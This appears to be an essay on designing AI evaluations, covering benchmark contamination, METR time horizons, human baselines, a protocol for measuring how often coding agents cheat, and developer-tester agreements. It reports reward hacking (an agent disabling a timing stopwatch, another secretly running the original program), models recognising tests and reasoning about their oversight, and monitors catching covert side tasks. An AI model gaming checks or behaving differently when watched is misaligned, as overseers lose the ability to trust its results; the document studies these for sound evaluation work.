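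In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose problems people had checked by hand. Eighteen months later, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems made up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that had not memorized the solutions could not have scored much higher than the best models already did.

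A developer can search its training data for the text of a test, but such a search often misses rephrased questions, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes. Test authors can help by putting a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that lets a search find copies of the file.

Outsiders usually have access only to the model. They can check whether it assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a test, but according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), this signal can be weak in modern models.

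*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a more direct method. The researchers give a model a test question and let it keep writing after the answer. One model that received problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, went on to write problems 67 to 70 in order. The researchers conclude that leakage worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models, which have not been fine-tuned. The method undercounts leaks because a problem counts only if the model reproduces it completely, and a model can learn a problem without being able to recite it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) makes the more general point that detection methods can find contamination but cannot prove that there is none.

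Preventing contamination works better, and it sometimes favours waiting to write the problems. A problem written after a model has finished training cannot be in its training data, so a group can keep its procedure for generating problems and use it to make a new set when the model arrives. However, outsiders have to trust the developer about when training ended, and an agent with web access can look up published answers during the test. The group also has to run earlier models on the new problems to compare them with the new model, since their old scores came from different problems.

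### Data that a model can generate

Models can now produce whole test environments. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 tasks in which a coding agent can cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting protected files. One model proposed scenarios ten at a time, and another scored each out of 30 for qualities such as realism. Scenarios with at least 24 points were kept, those below 18 were dropped, and people decided on the rest. A coding agent then built each task along with a harmless version, which shows whether a model can do the work at all. People inspected trial runs and repaired faulty checks.

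Generated data can also cover events that real transcripts seldom contain. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 500 invented transcripts in which agents steal model weights or sabotage research. One model wrote them, and another sent them back for revision until they looked realistic.

Models still need direction about what to test. Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent at Meta design benchmarks for AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the one the agent designed alone, so it was far too easy. On two other benchmarks, the scores were 83 and 91 when a person specified the topic in one sentence, and fell to 66 and 84 when a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the agent worked alone only once, so the exact figures mean little. But a group could save time by writing such instructions before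 the model arrives.

It is less clear how well results on synthetic data carry over to real cases. *EnterpriseRAG* compared five models on 282 invented contradictions between documents and 27 that occurred naturally. The models noticed contradictions about equally often in both sets, but their answers were less faithful to the documents in the invented cases. With only 27 natural cases, the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

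*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses synthetic data cautiously. Real transcripts contained too few clear violations to develop a detector, so the researchers added invented ones and excluded all of them from the final evaluation.

### Models that recognise tests

Models also recognise artificial tests other than Petri's scenarios. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of the replayed conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

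In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models the same kind of question about 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was ranked as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors. The researchers describe these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

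Telling a model that the situation is real does not help much. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were talking to real users still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

In tests for scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing or scoring it in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use. If the same happens in the cheating experiment, the measured rate of cheating may be too low or too high.

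Human ratings of realism are only a partial check. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) recruited 100 people to rate its scenarios, with five ratings for each. A scenario can seem natural to all five raters and still contain something that a model has learned to associate with tests.

Saved records of real work can make tests much harder to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, with one model imitating the tools that the agent called. A second model tried to tell the real ending of each session from the simulated one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the simulator was given the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. A group without such records could not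 have made its simulation this realistic, however good its model.

### Which data can wait

There are two good reasons to wait for a new model before collecting data: models can now label and generate much of it, and a data set made for last year's models may not fit this year's. The transcripts in HackBench, for example, come from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, and a newer model may cheat in other ways. Transcripts can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model behind a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in other models' ratings of how much it resembled a test, enough to change the ranking of the models they were comparing.

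These reasons apply most strongly to generated scenarios and test problems. A group can produce both during the test window if it already has the instructions, a few good examples and the checks. Old problems are still useful for comparing models if they have stayed private.

This is a reason to collect real transcripts continuously rather than build one large archive. Older conversations predict a new model's behaviour less accurately, but they remain useful. Even with WildChat, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Consent forms, a process for removing personal details and storage for the sessions can all be set up long before the new model is available.

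The argument for waiting for better coding agents does not apply to checkpoints and logs, because later models cannot recreate them. Records of last year's model may be of little use for understanding the new model's behaviour, but researchers can use them to see what has changed.

Only some human labels have to be collected in advance, since a model can do most of the reading once people have checked it. Flawed labels rarely cause an error message, and Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research left open whether collecting data counts as an easy-to-verify task. The group should therefore have people label a few hundred older transcripts in advance and write down the rules they used. When the new model arrives, two readers can apply the same rules to about 50 of its transcripts. If the AI judge agrees with these readers much less often than it agreed with the human labels on the older transcripts,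 the group needs to adjust the judge before reporting a rate.

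## Baselines that take time to establish

Even with reliable labels, a group that finds cheating in 10% of a new model's runs doesn't know whether human programmers or earlier models cheat as often on the same tasks, or whether its pipeline would give a lower figure for a more honest model. To find out, it needs results from people, from earlier models under identical conditions, and from models whose behaviour it already knows.

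### Timing people

For the human reference, the group could pay programmers to work on the same problems in the same harness. On the ordinary versions, the group can see whether honest work could succeed within the limits the model had. On the impossible versions, it can count how many people tamper with the tests and how many report that the tests are wrong. With 100 problems, three people per problem and an hour per attempt, this takes 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks for one person working full time. Several people can share the work, but somebody has to find them, brief them and check that they didn't use AI.

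METR's time horizon relies on the same kind of measurement. The original version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total, well over a year of work for one person. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, took a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.

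METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, because it gives more weight to very slow attempts. METR excluded all failed attempts, including about half of the attempts on the longer tasks, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

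Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match each model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the length of task that a model completes four times out of five:

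80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 put h at about 12 hours and imply a β of about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to a group that has only one chance to use a model's output.

The result also depends on who is timed. METR's participants had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

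The gap may be even larger in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show that a horizon from tidy, automatically scored tasks may reveal little about a particular workplace. They don't measure an error in METR's own data, because the comparison was between METR-style extrapolations and real work.

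The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

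### Why long tasks have estimated times

To get three successful completion times for one 40-hour task, METR would need six attempts if half of them fail and the failures take just as long. That is 240 hours of skilled work.

METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 (METR, 2026). For the rest, either nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, so a researcher estimated the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

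In March, METR (2026) checked such estimates against measured times for tasks that had both. It found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

These errors skew toward overestimates among the tasks with the longest listed times, which makes the best models' time horizons look too long. One correction for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but the method was so uncertain that METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

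Other reasonable choices also changed the figure. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though this improved the model's record. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to show whether it is right.

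The published intervals are correspondingly wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could do a 40-hour task, this measurement could not have settled whether the promise applied. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

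Comparisons between models are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. An error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error in a task's listed length affects every model, so much of it cancels out when two models are compared. The analysis could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

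METR published new measurements in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR now uses tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

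For one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A baseline that relies on staff judgment takes more work to maintain than a list of human completion times. METR can reuse a person's time on a task for every later model, but its staff have to read each new model's designs.

### Running earlier models again

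A time horizon evaluation needs about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. In practice METR needs at least one to two weeks, because its systems break, tasks need repairs, and several reviewers check the runs that may involve cheating. A group that wants to compare a new model with four earlier ones can't expect to evaluate all five within ten days.

Earlier results are only useful for comparison if the conditions stay the same. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed big changes to the harness, and some had never been close to the best of their time. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 even before Kwa and colleagues ran their earlier tests, so they used substitutes that OpenAI advertised as performing equally well.

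With the new tasks, the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Neither model had changed, but GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to 59 times as long.

At the same time, METR switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, but the overall effect on the horizons was fairly small. METR could check this only because the old harness still worked and the models were still available.

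This complicates the plan to build the harness on demand, because writing the code late has little benefit if it also delays thousands of runs. A group that writes its harness in the first two days of the window has no earlier results from it, so it must also run every comparison model during the window. To have those results before the window opens, the group needs to build the harness earlier and keep using it.

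A compromise is to run all the earlier models beforehand and repeat one of them when the new model arrives. With 1,000 runs per model, that means 2,000 runs in the window instead of 5,000. If the repeated model cheated in 10% of its runs the first time, the second figure should be between about 7% and 13% from chance variation alone. A result outside that range suggests that something in the harness, the grader or the company's service has changed, and the group should not compare the new model with the stored results until it has identified the change.

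### Models with a known flaw

Besides testing the grader, known-answer cases let the group correct the score. If the grader catches a known share of cheats and wrongly flags a known share of honest runs, then

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 3%, a model reported to cheat in 10% of its runs really cheats in about 8%, and one reported at 5% really cheats in about 2.3%. After this correction, the first model appears to cheat about three and a half times as often as the second, rather than twice as often.

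The easiest way to produce such cases is to give a model instructions. In its work on monitoring, METR told agents to carry out an extra task alongside an ordinary one while another model watched for it. Because METR had assigned the extra task, it knew when the monitor should raise the alarm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that detection depended on how strong the agent's model was relative to the monitor's.

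Instructions have two drawbacks in the cheating experiment. A judge that reads the whole transcript may see the order to cheat, and a model that obeys such an order may cheat more openly than one that does so unprompted. The group can avoid both by fine-tuning a model to have the flaw:

1. It takes an open model and fine-tunes copies on runs from a public collection such as MALT, with a different mix of cheating and honest runs for each copy, in the hope of getting one that cheats rarely, one that cheats sometimes and one that cheats often.
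2. It fine-tunes another copy on honest runs only, because the extra training may itself change how often the model cheats.
3. People read a random sample of each copy's runs to find out how often it really cheats.
4. Somebody gives the copies neutral names, and a colleague who does not know which is which runs them through the pipeline.

The pipeline passes if its corrected rates are close to the ones that people found. An agent can do most of the training, but reading the transcripts is slow. For a rate of 10%, a sample of 200 runs gives an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points. At half an hour per transcript, reading 200 for each of four copies takes 400 hours.

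A model fine-tuned to cheat may be a poor stand-in for one that cheats naturally, even if its cheating looks realistic. The fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment, making the model misbehave everywhere and therefore easy to catch. A monitor's success also depends on the agent's strength, so a pipeline that catches a flawed copy of last year's model may miss the same flaw in a stronger one. The group can keep the training data and instructions and use them to fine-tune the strongest open model shortly before the test.

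### Developers who no longer work without AI

Some baselines are easy to measure at one time and nearly impossible to measure later. METR's follow-up trial of developer productivity needed developers who were willing to do about half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said that working without it had become "like trying to get across the city walking", and another finished none of the tasks METR assigned them to do unaided.

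METR had cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50, which made the problem worse. But METR thought the main cause was the developers' higher expectations of AI, which will probably keep rising.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. If ten tasks take ten hours each by hand, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three, it saves 31 hours out of 100. If developers hold back the three tasks with the biggest savings, the measured saving is 7 hours out of 70, or 10%.

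METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it throughout. This would remove the temptation to hold back individual tasks, but developers who dislike working without AI would be even more likely to stay away. Its November pilot used an older model as the reference, so nobody had to work unaided. Later pilots could extend this into a chain of comparisons. If developers worked 1.5 times as fast with a future model as with Fable 5, they would work about 2.7 times as fast with it as with Opus 4.6. However, the chain won't show the speedup over unaided work unless somebody also compares one of the models with unaided work, and it breaks if a company withdraws a model before METR has compared it with its successor.

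Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress has a similar problem. Cotra explains that the company compares its present pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Nobody can measure that earlier rate again, so the comparison depends on benchmark scores recorded at the time. If some of those scores were too low, as METR suspected some of Anthropic's might be, the speedup might look larger or smaller than it is, depending on when in the earlier period the low scores were recorded.

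A safety group faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it wants to know in two years how much time agents save it, it has to pay staff to do some of its work by hand, though this is tedious, and time them while they still remember how. It also needs an early baseline for reading transcripts, because readers who have always had a model point out suspicious passages can't easily show what readers find without one.

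### Baselines that expire

Other baselines lose their value soon after researchers establish them. The usual cause is saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. On a 20-problem test, a model that solves 95% of such problems will get a perfect score about 36% of the time, and one that solves 99% will do so about 82% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence about which of the two was tested.

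Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. The differences between their scores could be noise. When MMLU's successor, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in early 2025, the top score was 13.4%. Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7% by 2026.

FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, saturated faster. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, about 14 months after launching it.

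METR's long tasks were useful for an even shorter time. METR released the larger suite at the end of January 2026, and its progress report for the period up to February already described the suite as nearly saturated. Forecasts made from a suite can become outdated as quickly. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with the task suite close to saturation.

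Tests of behaviour can also saturate at the bottom. If every new model cheats in 0 out of 1,000 runs, the group knows that each model's rate is probably below 0.3% on those tasks, but it can no longer rank the models or tell whether they have become more honest or have learned to recognise the test.

An expired baseline is still partly useful. The human times stay correct, the old models' results still show the trend, and the people who did the timing can do it again. The group mostly loses the work it put into tasks that were too easy by the time anyone used them, and it can reduce that loss by choosing longer tasks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives, they grow about threefold in six months. A group that needs six months to write tasks and time people on them should therefore choose tasks at least three times as long as those that today's best models complete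 in half of their attempts, even though these are the most expensive to time.

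## Protocols and agreements settled before the result

A group with reliable labels and a good baseline can still disagree about what its result means, as METR could have over its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing a scoring rule beforehand prevents only part of that disagreement. In a full protocol, researchers also write down the question, the measure, the sample size, the threshold, who will make a decision based on the result, and what that person must do.

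### A protocol for the cheating experiment

Suppose the previous model cheated in about 2% of its runs, and the group wants to know if the new one does so in 5%. A short protocol could look like this:

| Part | What the group writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new model cheat more often than the previous one on programming tasks that nobody can solve honestly? |
| Measure | Cheating runs divided by all runs. A run counts as cheating if the model tries to pass by any means other than solving the task as described, even if the attempt fails. |
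| Sample | 150 problems, six runs each, for both models, which makes 900 runs per model. Nobody stops the experiment early because of the results. |
| Scoring | An AI judge reads every run. People then read each run it flags and 50 others picked at random, without knowing which model produced them. Their verdict is final. |
| Threshold | The group reports an increase if the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates lies entirely above zero. |
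| Who decides | The developer's safety committee, in writing, within three working days. |
| What follows | After an increase, the developer releases the model only with a monitor that checks its code changes. If the group cannot finish, the developer acts as if there had been an increase. The group publishes the result in every case. |

A real protocol would need a few more lines, for instance on what to do if a model gets out of its isolated test environment.

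The definition of cheating has to be broad. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an AI that had to make a program run faster and instead disabled the stopwatch. Another had to recreate a program from scratch and secretly ran the original in the background. A definition limited to tampering with the tests would cover only the first case. The choice of problems matters as much, since Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one task after METR made the task hard enough.

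The AI judge's verdicts can't be final. If the judge caught every cheat but also flagged 3% of honest runs, a cheating rate of 2% would look like 5%. It would then flag about 44 of the previous model's 900 runs, which a person could read in 22 hours at half an hour each.

### How many runs the group needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of runs per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

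The 1.96 means that the group accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two models that cheat equally often. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With rates of 2% and 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

This assumes that every run is independent. Six runs on the same problem tend to go the same way, so they contain less information than runs on six different problems. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by

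1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per problem and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, six runs per problem raise the requirement by half, to about 880, which is why the protocol has 900. The 0.1 is a guess, and the group should replace it with a figure from its runs of earlier models. It also has to calculate the interval in the threshold rule by problem, not by run, or the interval will be too narrow.

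Even with 900 runs per model, the group has about a one-in-five chance of missing a real rise from 2% to 5%. Cutting that chance to one in ten would take about 780 independent runs per model instead of 585. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,800. The group has to decide in advance how small an increase it wants to detect, because that largely determines the computing power and reading time it needs.

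The rule against stopping early exists because results fluctuate. If the group checked its results at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant difference, its risk of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%.

### Why the draft is the easy part

A coding agent could write all of this in minutes, including the arithmetic. It could also simulate the experiment to check the sample size and point out phrases that two readers might interpret differently. But the text is worth little until people commit to it. The group has to choose its rules before it knows which ones would give the more convenient answer, and the developer has to agree in advance to act if a certain result occurs.

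This kind of commitment is rare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She worried that talk of outside auditors was premature. If a developer has agreed to a protocol like the one above, an auditor can at least check whether the group followed it and whether the developer kept its promises.

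Agreement between organisations can take weeks even when they know each other well. METR already had a confidentiality agreement and a shared chat channel with Anthropic when it reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final versions on 27 April. Much of those seven and a half weeks went into analysis, but a group with a ten-day window couldn't fit in even the first round of comments.

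### A security requirement that changed as it came due

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy publicly sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. The ASL-3 protections become mandatory when a model could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. They include security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

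In March 2025 the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model deployed under ASL-3, along with *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for changing the requirement just before it applied.

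The company gave two reasons. First, the danger from weapons of mass destruction came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's refusals) than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. Second, the other danger that triggered ASL-3 was AI that could automate a junior researcher's work, and there the threat was mostly sabotage by the AI itself.

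Both reasons may be right, but they would have been just as good six weeks earlier, when Anthropic published the previous version with the stricter wording. The changelog lists no new evidence since then, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic reconsidered the risk or found the requirement hard to meet. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

Having the rule in writing still helped, because Anthropic published the old wording, the new wording and its reasons, which gave critics something definite to object to. But the text did not bind the company, since an officer could ask Anthropic's own board to change it without anyone outside having to agree. A protocol for the cheating experiment would have the same weakness if the developer could raise the threshold the day before the result.

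### A survey that could not rule out much

By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in it:

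- On the most important question, whether the model could do the job within three months given modest improvements to its tools, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 1% and somebody who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- The title and opening line told respondents that the survey would help to rule a higher danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might nudge people towards lower estimates.
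- Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- With only 16 responses, the survey was weak evidence in any case.

Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the research staff and all of them had answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). In fact, one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR's original review objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one.

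METR agreed with the company that the risk was very low, but only because METR's own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. In March, METR had similarly said of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks. Evidence from a model's public use comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

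All of these faults would have been easy to fix before the survey went out. METR suggested adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage, and it recommended neutral wording and more respondents. A protocol could also have required the same follow-up for everyone, whatever their answers, and set a rule for missing answers. An agent could have produced such a questionnaire in minutes and might have spotted the loaded title if someone had asked. But METR got the questions only after the staff had answered them, and employees who already know how the company has interpreted a survey can't answer it again as if they didn't.

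### What outside testers have to agree with a developer

An outside group also needs an agreement with the developer on when it gets the model, for how long, what it can see and what it may publish. The documented times from 2025 and 2026 vary a lot:

| What the testers did | Year | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR tested GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 7 days |
| METR tested GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 3 working days |
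| METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 10 business days |
| METR assessed the risk of rogue AI agents at four companies | 2026 | 4 weeks |
| METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report | 2026 | 7½ weeks |
| METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 2026 | 11 weeks |

The four-week assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The eleven-week assessment required about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny, and METR took no payment for it. Broad studies of a company can run longer because no launch depends on them. A group that wants to test one new model can expect three weeks at most.

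The kind of access outside reviewers get has changed quickly. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, internal documents, and interviews with key staff. METR also had the company fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions the review depended on. It still asked Anthropic to specify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

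A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Lorica notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

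The right to publish took longer to settle. When METR finished its review in April 2026, Anthropic could still veto publication, although it removed nothing. The same terms applied to a lighter review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For the four-company assessment, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Сизов reports that Anthropic gave up its veto under the October 2026 terms. It may remove only information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data or model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

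METR had said in the spring that it wanted to remove the veto, so this clause took about half a year. The clause has solved only part of the problem, because Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment. But METR could tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

For the cheating experiment, the agreement should name the exact model version, since a result for an earlier version may not apply to the one people will use. It should give the group enough capacity for 900 runs within the first few days, and access to the model's written reasoning if the judge relies on it. The developer should also agree that the group can publish whatever it finds, with a short list of details it may withhold.

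Three state AI laws impose safety duties on developers, but none gives outside researchers a right to test a model before its release, so testers still have to negotiate access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law that adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

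### Will an early protocol ask the wrong question?

A protocol written before the model exists may test for outdated problems. Anthropic made this argument in October 2024, when it stopped committing to particular evaluations in advance. It wrote that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

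In the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, then noticed that its rules might have required a formal amendment first. It also found that the requirement to test every three months led staff to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still states that the company cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

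Anthropic dropped the specific tests but kept firm rules for when to treat a threshold as met. Under the 2025 policy, the company had to make a case that a model was safely below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Version 3.4 has a similar rule for AI-accelerated research. The threshold counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of its earlier pace and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In April 2026, seven months before announcing that it had met the threshold, the company clarified that "pace" meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

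A safety group can divide its protocol in the same way. Long before the model arrives, it can decide to measure cheating as a share of all runs, treat an increase from 2% to 5% as large enough to matter, count an unfinished test as a bad result, and require a named committee to respond within three days. It can leave the 150 problems, the prompts, the judge and the list of known kinds of cheating until the window opens, as long as it freezes them before it sees any results from the new model.

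If the model cheats in a way nobody anticipated, the readers can count it under the broad definition, apply the same standard to the previous model's runs, and publish the totals with and without the new kind of cheating. A test for a danger outside the protocol is a separate experiment, and the group should label it exploratory.

Leaving details open does make abuse possible. Anthropic used a survey to fill a gap in its policy, and its chief executive and one other officer judged whether the evidence was good enough. Someone outside the organisation should therefore see the details before the run, even if only for a day.

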